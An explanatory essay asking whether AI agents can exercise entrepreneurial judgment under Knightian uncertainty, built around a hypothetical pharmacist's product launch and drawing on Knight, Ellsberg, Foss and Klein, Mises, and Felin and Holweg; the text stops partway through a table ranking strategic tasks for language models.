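# Can AI systems perform entrepreneurial judgment under genuine uncertainty?

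## What entrepreneurs do, and what economists mean by uncertainty

In economics, an entrepreneur is someone who starts or redirects a business before anyone can know whether it will be profitable. Economists credit entrepreneurs with several services: bearing losses that no insurer will cover, noticing chances for profit that other people have missed, and introducing new products and methods that replace old ones. Whether these services have to come from a person has become a practical question now that AI systems can write to suppliers, set prices and spend money. The answer depends a good deal on which service is meant, and also on the meaning of "uncertainty", which economists use in two senses that are easy to confuse.

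### One launch, four functions

A hypothetical founder has spent ten years as a pharmacist supplying care homes. She has watched the homes throw medicine away because it arrives in monthly packs and doctors change prescriptions mid-month. She has designed a countertop machine that packs each resident's doses one day at a time, and she plans to rent it out. The prototype works. A factory will build 500 machines for $400,000, which is everything she has plus a loan against her house. Nobody has rented such a machine to a care home before, and she has to decide whether to place the order.

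People call all of this "entrepreneurship", but its parts are fairly easy to separate. First, the pharmacist noticed the waste. Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school (a tradition that studies markets as processes of discovery), made noticing central to the subject in *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973). He called it alertness, which means noticing a profit opportunity that others have overlooked, without having searched for it. The absence of search is important to the definition. Kirzner explained in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process* (1997) that other people's earlier errors create the opportunity, and nobody suspects it exists until someone alert notices it. Teraji (2021), in *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search*, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. People who search know what information they lack, whereas people who have overlooked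 an opportunity are unaware that there is anything to look up, so the discovery surprises them. The pharmacist was not surveying care homes for business ideas when she saw the bins. An AI system instructed to find business opportunities appears to be searching, so Kirzner's definition raises a problem for calling such a system alert, even before anyone has tested one.

The pharmacist's machine is also a new product. Joseph Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911) defines entrepreneurs as people who carry out new combinations, and it lists five kinds: a new product, method of production, market, source of supply or form of organisation. If the machine succeeds, the firms that make monthly packs will lose business to it, which Schumpeter called creative destruction. By 1942 he expected teams of specialists to make innovation routine. In *Creativity and/or Alertness*, Kirzner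 (1999) recalls that he once distinguished sharply between Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who upsets a market in balance, and his own, who moves an unbalanced market closer to balance. The pharmacist seems to do some of both, because she corrects an old error and would also take business from existing firms.

She commits herself by placing the order, not by noticing or inventing. Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein, in *Organizing Entrepreneurial Judgment* (2012), treat this commitment as the defining act of entrepreneurship. By entrepreneurial judgment they mean deciding how to commit resources under uncertainty when no rule or calculation gives the answer. Foss (2024), in *How Is Strategy Useful in a World of Knightian Uncertainty?*, applies the idea to Thomas Edison, who set out to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan with current from a few large dynamos. Edison ran his first wires through existing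 gas lines and charged by a meter much like the gas companies' own, so that customers would find the system familiar. His laboratory could test filaments and dynamos separately, but he had little data on the scheme as a whole. Foss doubts that anyone can fully explain, even now, why Edison chose it over others.

Foss adds that rules cannot remove the need for judgment. Anyone who follows a rule must first choose it, and a rule for choosing rules must itself be chosen, so at some point the decider judges without a rule. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not favour people over machines, because a computer program's chain of rules also ends somewhere, at whatever its designers or its training put there. It is still open to dispute whether that stopping point counts as the machine's judgment or its makers'.

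Once she places the order, she has promised fixed payments to other people: $400,000 to the factory, interest to the lender and wages to her two technicians. She keeps any rental income left over, or absorbs the shortfall, which makes her what economists call the residual claimant. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) traced profit to this arrangement, in which entrepreneurs contract for labour and materials in advance at fixed rates and learn only later what the product will sell for. Knight also held that responsibility and control go together, because hardly anyone will guarantee another person's pay without the power to direct the work, or take direction without such a guarantee.

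| Function | What it requires | In the pharmacist's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Alertness | Knowledge of a trade, close enough to see what is going wrong; no capital | Seeing the wasted medicine |
| New combination | Imagination, and authority to put resources to a new use | Designing the machine and offering it for rent |
| Entrepreneurial judgment | Knowledge, imagination, and authority over the resources at stake | Deciding to order 500 machines |
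| Bearing uncertainty | Capital to lose | Paying the factory, the lender and the technicians whatever happens |

One person need not do all four. Schumpeter thought that whoever lent the money bears the loss from a failed venture, not the entrepreneur as such. Kirzner's pure entrepreneur owns nothing. So a machine could, in principle, do one of the four things in the table and be useless at another.

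### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight argued that without uncertainty, managers would be "laborers among laborers", doing routine work for ordinary wages. Change alone would not alter this, because if everyone knew the odds of every possible event, firms could budget for their losses in advance and nobody would earn a profit for facing them. Knight therefore had to explain when people can know the odds, and he did so by classifying the ways people arrive at a probability.

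The cleanest kind is a priori probability, where the cases are identical except for factors that are really indeterminate, and one can compute the odds from general principles. A perfect die is an example. Knight remarks that it would be ridiculous to throw one a few hundred thousand times to find out how often it lands on each face. Probabilities of this kind almost never occur in business.

Statistical probabilities are estimated by counting past cases. Nobody can deduce how many buildings in a town will burn next year, but anyone with good records can sort the buildings into types, count how many of each type burned in past years, and expect roughly the same proportion again. The estimate is never exact, since no two buildings are quite alike, but it is often accurate enough to base business decisions on.

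Knight's illustration, which he took from the German economist Hans von Mangoldt, is a champagne cellar where some of the bottles burst. In an example with invented numbers, filling a bottle costs $9 and one in ten bursts. Ten bottles then cost $90 and leave nine to sell, so each bottle sold has cost $10. In a cellar of 10,000 bottles, if they burst independently of one another, the number lost will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in nineteen years out of twenty. Whether the proportion is large or small makes little difference, provided it is steady. The producer can treat the loss as a cost, like glass or labour, and include it in the price customers pay. The pharmacist can treat motor failures the same way. If the supplier of the motor in her machine has sold 80,000 motors and replaced 2 per cent of them within a year, she can budget for ten replacements among her 500 machines.

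Knight's remaining category is estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His own example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer "figures" on the proposition as far as he can and arrives at an estimate. He cannot compute the chance that he is wrong from general principles, and he cannot look it up because there are too few cases like his to tabulate. The pharmacist is in the same position when judging whether care homes will rent the machines, because there is no large set of past launches of dose-packing machines to calculate the odds from.

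Knight used "risk" for situations where someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. Later writers call the second Knightian uncertainty, or genuine uncertainty, and it is why insurers can't cover the pharmacist's launch.

Someone in her position estimates how many homes will rent, and also how far to trust that estimate. Knight insisted on keeping the two judgments separate because what people do depends as much on their confidence as on how favourable the prospect looks. He said little about how the mind produces either one. He thought it seems to infer from past experience as a whole, much as people guess a distance without a tape measure.

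Knight did not mean this definition to be absolute. He conceded that nothing in experience is wholly unique, so one can always group a case with others by defining the class loosely enough. The pharmacist could count all the medical devices that small firms launched in the past decade, or all the businesses that pharmacists ever started. Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on such a number, but that was a guess about the statistics of 1921, and it is perhaps the weakest part of his doctrine. Anyone who finds a class that does predict outcomes has turned some of the uncertainty into risk, and we can only learn by trying how much can be converted this way.

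Knight also described another way of forming a group, which bears more directly on machines. One can collect different decisions by the same person, rather than similar decisions by different people, and see how often that person is right. Employers constantly do a rough version of this. Knight thought the capacity to form correct judgments in some field was the main thing that makes a person useful in business, and that the way to gauge it is to check how the person's predictions turn out. A track record can therefore show that somebody judges well even though no calculation would have supplied the probability in any single case. Knight called this capacity "the characteristic human activity", but the procedure does not require the judge to be human.

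### Ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

Most economists after Knight did not use his distinction. *Uncertainty and Enterprise* (Bhidé 2025) traces the standard models to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman. These models assume that a rational person can assign a probability to any possibility, even a unique one. The probability is subjective and can be inferred from the bets the person will accept. The argument is that someone whose bets fit no set of probabilities could accept a "Dutch book", a package of bets that loses money whatever happens. On this view, the pharmacist has a subjective probability of success whether or not she admits it. Bhidé replies that people in business do not reason this way and do not seem to go bankrupt as a result. If the standard view were right, though, the question about AI would be only whether the machine's probabilities are better than the pharmacist's.

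The best-known challenge to it came from Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player wins $100 for correctly betting on the color of one ball drawn from the urn. The player first chooses between betting on red and betting on black, and then, with the same urn, between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

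| Bet | Average value | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| Black | somewhere from $0 to $66.7 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | somewhere from $33.3 to $100 | $33.3 |
| Black or yellow | $66.7 | $66.7 |

Most people choose red over black in the first choice, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" in the second. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. If probability explains the first choice, these people think black is less likely than red. But both bets in the second choice pay on yellow, so they differ only in whether they also pay on red or on black, and the same people now choose black. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, although the choices are deliberate and orderly. He put them to leading economists and statisticians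 and gave them time to reflect. Some, including Savage, whose axioms underlie the standard theory, violated the axioms and stood by their choices.

Ellsberg called this condition ambiguity. The player can list the possible outcomes (a red, black or yellow ball) but does not know the probabilities of two of them.

There is a precise rule that yields the common pattern. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suppose that a person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution keeps a whole set of them in play, and values each option by its average under the least favourable member of the set. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

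V(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)]

where *C* is the set of distributions the person considers possible, *u* measures what each outcome is worth, and E_P is the average under distribution *P*. The person then picks the option with the highest value, hence the name maxmin. For the urn, write λ for the chance of black, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and let a dollar count as a unit of worth. A bet on red averages 100 × 1/3, or $33.3, whatever λ may be. A bet on black averages 100λ, which in the worst case is 0, and 0 is the value maxmin gives it. The right-hand column of the table holds the maxmin values of all four bets, and they reproduce what most people choose.

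Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if following this rule. The main departure from the standard theory is a weaker independence condition. The usual condition says that someone who prefers one option to another will still do so after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option offers the same thing whatever happens, which leaves room for hedging. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The urn shows why this might be sensible. Under the rule, a bet on black alone is worth 0, and so is a bet on yellow alone. If the player instead tosses a coin and bets on black for heads and yellow for tails, the chance of winning is half of λ plus half of (2/3 −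 λ), which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The mixed bet is worth $33.3 because each bet covers the other's worst case.

Valuing a bet on black at zero is still very pessimistic, because it gives full weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls. Ellsberg's own, milder rule takes a weighted average of the bet's value under the best guess and its value in the worst case. If the best guess is thirty black balls and it gets a quarter of the weight, a bet on black is worth $8.3. People following this rule still prefer red, as they do whenever the best guess gets less than full weight.

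### Outcomes that nobody has listed

We can take a minimum over λ only if we already know that λ is the chance of drawing black and that the urn contains only red, black and yellow balls. Gilboa and Schmeidler define an option as a function that assigns a result to every possible state of the world, so we have to list the states before we can apply their theory.

The pharmacist can write part of such a list. She knows that care homes will have rented between 0 and 500 machines by the end of the year, but she does not know the probability of each number. Now suppose that two years later care-home inspectors begin to treat the machine's log as the legal record of who received which dose, and that homes rent the machine for the log and hardly care about the packing. When she placed the order, she had not given that outcome any probability, even a low one, because it was not on her list. Foss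 calls the first condition ambiguity and the second unawareness, and notes that they affect behaviour differently.

She could make the list formally complete by adding a last line, "anything else", but the rule also requires a figure for what the launch would pay in that event, and she has no idea what that is. If she enters a total loss and allows that the event might be certain, maxmin will rule out every launch. Any middling figure would be made up. In the urn, the player knew that a third of the balls were red, which limited the possibilities for the rest. Nothing limits "anything else", which could include a ruinous lawsuit or the best thing that ever happens to the firm.

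The pharmacist could reduce some of this uncertainty by lending ten machines to ten homes for a month, which might teach her a good deal about demand. Foss allows that experiments often turn ambiguity, and even unawareness, into risk. He reserves the phrase "Knightian uncertainty proper" for the decisions that remain, which allow only one trial and change the conditions under which people make them, as lighting lower Manhattan did. The pharmacist's order lies somewhere in between, since she cannot learn from a pilot what inspectors will do once hundreds of the machines are in use.

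Scholars disagree about which condition Knight had in mind. *Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research* (Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 238 articles from seven disciplines and found fair agreement within disciplines but little across them. Foss says that ambiguity is now the dominant reading in formal economics. *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024) instead draws on Knight's book and his unpublished notes and letters to argue that in true uncertainty the set of possibilities is itself unknowable, because free human choices keep changing what is possible. Bhidé prefers a more modest definition, limited to doubts that arise from information people know they are missing, which excludes unknown unknowns.

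Knight's text gives some support to each reading. His test is whether one can group the case with others, and it doesn't address whether one can list the possible outcomes. The manufacturer enlarging his works could probably have listed his possible outcomes well enough, which fits Bhidé's reading. Yet Knight also mentions, almost in passing, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected" that one can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. It seems best to follow his test and use "Knightian uncertainty" for every case too singular to group, and "ambiguity" for the milder cases among these, where the list of possible outcomes is complete.

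The difference between ambiguity and an incomplete list of outcomes matters a great deal for machines. Under ambiguity, a computer can apply a definite rule such as maxmin in a fraction of a second, once somebody has supplied the set of distributions and decided how cautious to be. When the list of outcomes is incomplete, neither a computer nor the pharmacist can apply such a rule. Unlisted outcomes therefore count against AI only if people have some way of coping with them that machines lack, and the later disputes are mostly about whether they do.

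### What an AI agent is, and what to ask of it

Most of the AI systems in question are built around a large language model, or LLM. An LLM is first trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and in doing so it learns a great deal about the world that the text describes. Further training rewards it for useful answers and for solving problems, and teaches it to reason and use tools. An AI agent is a system built around such a model that pursues a goal over many steps. At each step, ordinary software gives the model an instruction and a record of what has happened so far, the model produces the next action (such as sending an email, opening a web page or paying an invoice), and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow, and somebody has to give it the email account, the payment card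 and, usually, the goal.

Knight took people's liability to err as a hint that their thinking is not mechanical, since "machines, generally speaking, do not make mistakes", though he warned against drawing conclusions from the crude machines of his day. Language models make mistakes frequently, often for reasons their makers cannot trace. Making mistakes therefore no longer distinguishes people from machines, and the comparison has to rest on what each can do.

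The question "Can AI be an entrepreneur?" is too vague to settle by observation. It needs to specify which entrepreneurial function is meant, because a system that spots wasted medicine in a million invoices may have no capital to lose on the remedy. It also needs a standard. Matching the typical founder, many of whom fail, is much easier than matching the best, and in either case the fair comparison is with people who decide on the same information, before the results are known. Success in a market where everyone can list the possible outcomes also doesn't settle whether a system would succeed in a market where they can't.

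A test of an AI agent's judgment also depends on how much people have decided beforehand. An owner who chooses the goals and then delegates has already exercised what Foss and Klein call original judgment. Whoever takes over exercises only derived judgment, within limits the owner has set. Suppose the pharmacist gives an agent her design, her $400,000 and a list of care homes, and the agent rents out all 500 machines. That would show that the agent can sell well, but not that it could have done her part of the work. Testing that would require giving it only the $400,000 and the ten years of delivery records, without mentioning medicine in the bins.

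## The view that judgment belongs to owners who choose the ends

Peter Klein, who teaches entrepreneurship at Baylor University, denies that an AI agent could do the pharmacist's part of the work. In *AI and Human Judgment* (Baylor University, 24 August 2026), a short article for managers, he argues that AI excels at derived judgment. It can recommend prices, assess risk exposure and generate alternative courses of action under criteria that people have set. In his view, it cannot originate the ends that these calculations serve or take responsibility for a decision whose outcome nobody could have known.

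The article mostly asserts this view. The reasons for it come from the Austrian school economist Ludwig von Mises and from the theory of the firm that Klein developed with Nicolai Foss.

### Ends, means and ownership

Mises built his economics on the definition "Human action is purposeful behavior." In the opening chapter of *Human Action* (1949), which Mises Daily reprints as *Acting Man*, he argues that a person acts only when she feels some uneasiness, imagines a state of affairs that would suit her better, and expects that she can do something to bring it about. A reflex, such as a knee jerk, involves none of this. According to a later chapter in the Mises Institute's *Human Action*, the universe contains only things, and a thing becomes a means when somebody plans to use it for an end and does so. The pharmacist's $400,000 became a means of packing medicine only because she wanted something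 and had a plan that used the money.

Foss and Klein supply the part about owners. In its strongest form, the whole argument runs as follows.

1. To act is to use means for an end that the actor has chosen.
2. Under Knightian uncertainty, somebody has to judge which use of the means will serve the end best.
3. A person who judges that an untried idea is valuable usually cannot explain or prove its worth well enough for others to pay her for the judgment.
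4. She therefore has to own assets and act on the judgment herself.
5. An owner may let other people decide things, but they decide within her limits and for her ends. Her judgment is original and theirs is derived.
6. An AI system works toward ends that people gave it, with resources that belong to somebody else.
7. However capable it is, it exercises only derived judgment.

This view rests on two arguments, one about ends and one about ownership, and Klein has relied on each at different times. In *Original and Derived Judgment*, the paper that set out the distinction, Foss, Foss and Klein (2006) reserve original judgment "exclusively" for owners. The Baylor article instead defines it as setting goals, defining priorities and accepting responsibility for outcomes. The pharmacist meets both definitions because she owns the money and chose the goal. A machine might meet only the first, because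 a legislature could change the law to let it own assets and bear losses but could not give it ends of its own.

### Why nobody can buy judgment

Foss and Klein (2004), in *Entrepreneurship and the Economic Theory of the Firm*, went through the usual accounts of what entrepreneurs do and asked whether each activity requires a firm. A creative person doesn't need one, because an unimaginative owner can hire her as a consultant. Kirzner's alert person doesn't either, since employees can notice things too. They concluded that only someone who exercises judgment needs to own assets, because she can't sell her judgment on a market.

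They give several reasons why that market is missing. The economist Yoram Barzel pointed out that some services are very hard to measure. If the pharmacist sold her opinion about care homes for a fee, the buyer could not tell how carefully she had formed it, and she would lose nothing by being wrong. Her own $400,000 acts as a bond because she loses money if she is wrong. In Mark Casson's account, the entrepreneur believes that she is right and everyone else is wrong, and she may be unable to describe what she sees well enough for others to work out what it is worth. Knight added that a single success may be luck, and that once a long track record has shown what her judgment is worth, employers will bid for it and her profit will become a wage.

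Knight's point is harder to apply to AI, because a model can build up a record that no single person can. The pharmacist might launch three businesses in her life, but a developer could have one model decide on thousands of launches for different clients, who could compare its decisions with the results. If the model did well, they would know roughly what its judgment was worth and could buy it by subscription. Foss and Klein might answer that judgment with a known price is no longer entrepreneurial, as Knight's account implies. That seems fair, but an owner who can rent proven judgment has less need to supply her own. She would still have to judge whether a record from other launches applies to hers, and if her launch is truly singular, she can't settle that from the record alone.

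Even among people, the market for judgment isn't entirely closed. In *Entrepreneurship as Agreement Under Uncertainty*, Klein writes that founders and investors often picture a project's future in incompatible ways, particularly when the product is novel or when outsiders cannot see how the resources would produce the result. To get around this, some founders begin with their own savings because nobody else can make sense of the idea yet. Others build prototypes, stage demonstrations and tell stories until investors understand enough to join. Foss, Klein and Murtinu (2025), in *Entrepreneurial Judgment, Uncertainty, and Resource Mobilization*, add that the two sides can deal with different sources of uncertainty one at a time. The pharmacist might first show a lender that the machine packs doses correctly, and argue about demand later. So the claim that nobody can buy judgment is best read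 as a matter of degree, and it applies most strongly to the most unusual projects.

Owners also let people act on ideas they have not explained to anyone. Foss and Klein mention 3M, which gives its researchers time to use almost as they like, in the hope of unplanned discoveries. A researcher there can use the company's equipment to follow a hunch she could not justify. She doesn't need to own anything as long as an owner trusts her with some resources. An owner could trust an AI agent with a budget in the same way.

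The researcher's judgment is derived in Foss and Klein's terms, but it can still be substantial. In *Internal organization*, a chapter of their book on judgment, Foss and Klein (2012) describe firms giving employees at every level more discretion because markets change too fast for detailed orders. The 2006 paper was explicitly a theory of delegation under Knightian uncertainty. Klein therefore concedes a great deal when he grants that AI excels at derived judgment. Yet he also holds, in the Baylor article, that AI works "within defined parameters" and that people become indispensable once outcomes are unknowable. These claims are hard to reconcile without qualification. If AI excels at everything the 2006 paper called derived judgment, then it already copes with Knightian uncertainty and falls short of original judgment only because it has no ends or property. If it excels only at pricing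 and forecasting, then hired managers still do much of the derived judgment, and Klein has overstated what AI can do.

### A founder and an agent told to make a profit

An investor hires a founder, gives her $400,000 and tells her only to make a profit. She settles on care homes and comes up with the dose-packing machine. In one sense she has chosen ends. Mises noted that people also use "ends" for intermediate ends, which someone pursues only as a means to something else. The founder chose three intermediate ends: a trade, a product and a group of customers. She did not choose profit, which is itself intermediate for the investor, who presumably wants the money for something.

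An AI agent given the same money and instruction would also have to choose a trade, a product and customers. As far as decisions about the business go, either those choices make both the founder's and the agent's judgment original, or both exercise derived judgment because the investor fixed the goal.

The founder took the job for ends of her own outside the business, perhaps a salary or a reputation, and she can bargain, resign, or refuse to sell something she thinks harmful. An AI agent may also refuse some tasks, because its makers trained it to, but it did not take the job to get something else. This difference is probably the best support for Klein's distinction. But it isn't obvious that the founder's private ends make her better at running the investor's company. Investors tend to see those ends as a hazard and design pay and contracts to limit their effect.

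The instruction to make a profit also leaves a lot undecided. Rapp and Olbrich (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real-structuredness*, separate four things that an entrepreneur may have to judge: what her options will lead to, how to value the results, how to reach a decision when no procedure finds the best one, and which goals to pursue when they are unclear or in conflict. Their example is a cheese-maker who cares about profit, having enough cash, how much uncertainty she bears and creating jobs in her community. If she gave an agent those four goals without ranking them, it would have to decide how much profit a job is worth, or ask her. The Baylor article counts defining priorities as original judgment, so by that definition the agent would exercise a little judgment whenever its instructions didn't set the priorities, though by the 2006 definition it would exercise none, since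 it owns nothing. Even if Klein is right that machines cannot choose goals, choosing goals is only one of the four kinds of judgment.

Klein could say that an agent falling back on its training has not chosen anything. But that objection fits poorly with Mises's views. He allowed in *Acting Man* that causes may wholly determine what people value, and he thought that someone acts whether the impulse comes from clear deliberation or a buried desire. The pharmacist did not choose to be bothered by waste. If her ends can have causes and still be hers, we cannot deny that an agent's ends are its own merely because they came from training.

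Mises did require a conscious mind. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, he wrote that action is conscious behaviour that springs from judgments of value. He called it quasi-action when animals behaved as if they had aims, because he found no trace of a conscious mind behind their behaviour. On his terms, whether an AI system can choose ends depends on whether it is conscious and can feel uneasy about anything. There is no accepted test for that, and the Baylor article does not discuss it.

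Mises attributed minds to other people because treating them as thinking, acting beings works, both in daily life and in research. If the easiest way to predict an AI agent's next email is to ask what the agent is trying to achieve, that is a similar reason to treat it as an actor. The reason isn't conclusive, since the same approach helps with animals, and Mises stopped short of calling them actors. He left open whether nonhuman beings might think and act in some different way, a question he thought the human mind could not answer.

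### A claim about machines or about a word

Some followers of Mises do make claims about how AI works. In *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, Van den Hauwe (2023) argues that machine-learning models will never develop intentions because they are only equations that turn an input into an output. He also thinks that artificial general intelligence, a machine that copes with the world's problems about as well as a person does, is impossible because the mind is too complex to model mathematically.

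This would settle the matter if it were right, but the argument about equations does not prove it. Equations that describe a system leave out intentions whether or not the system has them, and so does a description of nerve cells. Mises made a similar point about a gun. Someone who studies its firing as physics and chemistry leaves out the shooter's purpose, which does not show that there was none. The argument about complexity assumes that engineers would have to model the mind before they could match its abilities, but developers train language models without any such model. Van den Hauwe also wrote in 2023 that every successful use of AI was narrow. Agents that use a single model to write code, negotiate with suppliers and plan a week's work do not fit that description well.

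Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that public planners could not replace the market however good their AI was, because abolishing the market would remove the entrepreneurs whose initiative drives it, and AI cannot recreate them. His main target is central planning, and the failure of planning would not show that an AI agent trading in a market for a private owner lacks initiative.

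Foss and Klein's claim about owners follows from how they define "judgment", not from any theory of computers. On their definition, a hired chief executive who reinvents a company exercises derived judgment, while an heir who inherits the company and keeps him on exercises original judgment. If an AI agent replaced the executive, its judgment would still be derived, even if it were more capable than any person. So AI exercises only derived judgment on their definition, but this shows very little about what AI can do.

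Evidence can still show whether a definition identifies something important. In *My Contributions to Entrepreneurship Theory*, published in Mises Wire, Klein holds that owners earn profits by judging well and that competition tends to move resources toward those who judge better. To test whether this stays true once agents do the work, one could give two hundred owners the same agent and the same capital. Half would choose the line of business and set detailed goals, while the other half would tell the agent to make a profit and then leave it alone. If both halves did equally well over several years, owners would still be choosing ends, but their choices would explain little about which firms succeed. If the first half did much better, especially in new markets, that would support Klein's view. The shops and cafés that agents have run are evidence here only to the extent that their owners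 left the goals open.

To test the claim about ends, we can observe what an agent does in situations its instructions don't cover. If its priorities changed with every rewording of the prompt, that would support Klein's view. If it kept the same priorities from one firm to the next without being asked to, and gave up profit to protect them, it would have something much like ends of its own, though few owners would want to hire it.

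### The owner who only picks the agent

Foss and Klein would probably reply that the hands-off owners in this experiment have exercised original judgment too. Each chose, or at least accepted, this agent, decided to fund it and kept the power to dismiss it. Klein already counted selecting and monitoring employees, and delegating decisions to them, as part of the owner's judgment when he summarised his work for Mises Wire, so this reply would not be invented to exclude machines. Foss and Klein trace the idea to Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school, who wrote in 1871 that in a large firm the entrepreneur's part may shrink to allocating wealth by general categories and to the "selection and control of persons". Mises called the hired manager the entrepreneur's "junior partner".

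These choices can be hard. If an agent loses the pharmacist's $400,000 on its first launch, she has to decide whether it judged badly or was unlucky, and she can't tell from one case. She also has to decide how tightly to restrict it. Foss and Klein describe the same problem with employees, where rules against misusing a firm's assets also tend to stop people from finding new uses for them. An agent that needs approval for every purchase above $50 can do little harm, but it will also miss bargains. No formula gives the right limit in a business without precedents, and the owner is the one entitled to set it.

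No amount of delegation could count against this reply. The pharmacist could ask a second agent which agent to hire and when to dismiss it, and Foss and Klein could then say that she chose the second agent. She will always have made the first delegation. A pensioner who put her savings into a fund years ago and has not looked at it since also made the first delegation, but few people would call her an entrepreneur. Judgment in this minimal sense cannot explain why one firm prospers and another fails, although it does identify who has the power to shut the business down.

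Klein himself seems to mean more by "judgment" than an owner's choice of ends. He warns in the Baylor article that automation may leave judgment to a shrinking group of senior leaders, because managers learn to judge by making consequential choices and seeing how they turn out. That makes judgment a skill that both owners and hired managers acquire, and a definition can't settle whether a machine can acquire it too.

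## The view that AI extrapolates from the past while entrepreneurs form theories

If judgment is a skill, a machine may lack it because of how it learns, regardless of who owns the assets. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make this argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI predicts from existing data, whereas people can believe something the data do not yet support and then run experiments that produce new data.

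Felin and Holweg describe the usual standard of rationality as data-belief symmetry, which means holding each belief only as firmly as the evidence warrants. They call a mismatch between belief and evidence data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists mostly treat this as a fault, and Felin and Holweg accept that it often is one. But they think new knowledge depends on it, because somebody has to take an idea seriously before there is any evidence for it. The pharmacist has no figures showing that care homes will rent her machine. Her belief that they will gives her a reason to test the idea by lending out ten machines, and the loans would produce figures that nobody had before.

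Felin and Holweg argue that an LLM cannot go beyond its data in this way, because it learns which words tend to go together in existing text and so repeats whatever people have written most often. They imagine an LLM in 1633 trained on everything written up to then. It would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because nearly every text put the Earth at the centre. It would probably give a more favourable answer about astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had endorsed in print.

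Felin and Holweg also compare LLMs with children. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words in her first five years, while the LLMs of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Yet the child soon produces sentences unlike any she has heard, which Felin and Holweg take as a sign that people form theories and don't just absorb data. The comparison shows that children learn from far less data than LLMs, but it doesn't establish what a system can do once it has learned from far more.

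### Flight before the Wright brothers

Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, the evidence for its chances was discouraging. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out in 1888 that no flying bird weighed more than fifty pounds, and that the heaviest, such as turkeys and bustards, struggled to take off. Simon Newcomb, a leading astronomer, added that even the condor, much lighter than a man, was said to fly with difficulty after a large meal. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought flying machines impossible, and *The New York Times* guessed that success would take between one and ten million years. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died in a flying accident in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed publicly nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

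A system that learned from this record would presumably have predicted that people would not fly soon. Felin and Holweg think any rational Bayesian, someone who adjusts probabilities to fit the evidence, would have agreed.

Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts and read them to find out why each had failed. They also watched how birds' wings moved in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at birds' weight. They decided they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, measured how wings of different shapes performed at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also asked the US Weather Bureau for advice on a test site with steady wind, open space, soft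 ground and privacy.

LeConte and the Wrights drew opposite conclusions from the same birds, so the data alone did not determine which facts mattered. The Wrights used their theory of what a flying machine must do to decide where to look. This is the most persuasive part of the argument.

The part about belief is weaker. Felin and Holweg concede that they picked the example "opportunistically" and that it is hard to tell in advance whether such a belief is deluded or just early. Langley also believed in flight, despite much the same evidence against it. Belief may explain why both he and the Wrights tried, but not why only the Wrights succeeded. The way the Wrights divided up the problem and tested each part is a more plausible explanation for their success.

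A person could find a wind tunnel worth building without believing in flight. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that powered flight is feasible at 1 per cent. A test costs $100. If flight is feasible, the test has an even chance of revealing a good wing, which would be worth $50,000. Otherwise it reveals nothing. On average the test is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $250, so the sceptic should pay for it while still thinking flight very unlikely. Felin and Holweg obscure this possibility because they measure the strength of a belief by the person's willingness to act on it. By that measure the sceptic is a believer, and the claim that new knowledge requires belief ahead of the evidence becomes almost true by definition.

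But this calculation works only if somebody has already thought of a wind tunnel and has some basis for the 1 per cent. A theory helps with thinking of the right test. So we need to know whether an AI system can work out what to test, and we can find out by watching it work.

### Which strategic tasks suit a language model

*Mean Articulation Machines*, published in the journal *Strategy Science* in March 2026, gives a more detailed account of where LLMs should fail. Its title refers to the idea that LLMs excel at putting into words the centre of what people have already written on a subject. At each step, an LLM assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A few common continuations get most of the probability, and the software that picks the next token usually picks one of them. If 90 per cent of the training text attributed *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10 per cent to Marlowe,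 the model would name Shakespeare almost every time, rather than nine times in ten.

The article then ranks strategic tasks by how well a system can do them using patterns in existing text. The right-hand column below shows how the ranking applies to the pharmacist.

| Difficulty for LLMs | Tasks | In the pharmacist's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Searching, combining documents, applying standard frameworks | Summarising the rules on medicines in care homes |
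| Moderate | Drawing analogies, recombining familiar ideas, routine calculation | Suggesting that she rent out machines the way other firms rent out photocopiers |
| Hard | Explaining puzzling observations, tracing causes, breaking with an industry's habits | Working out why homes throw medicine away, and what would stop it |
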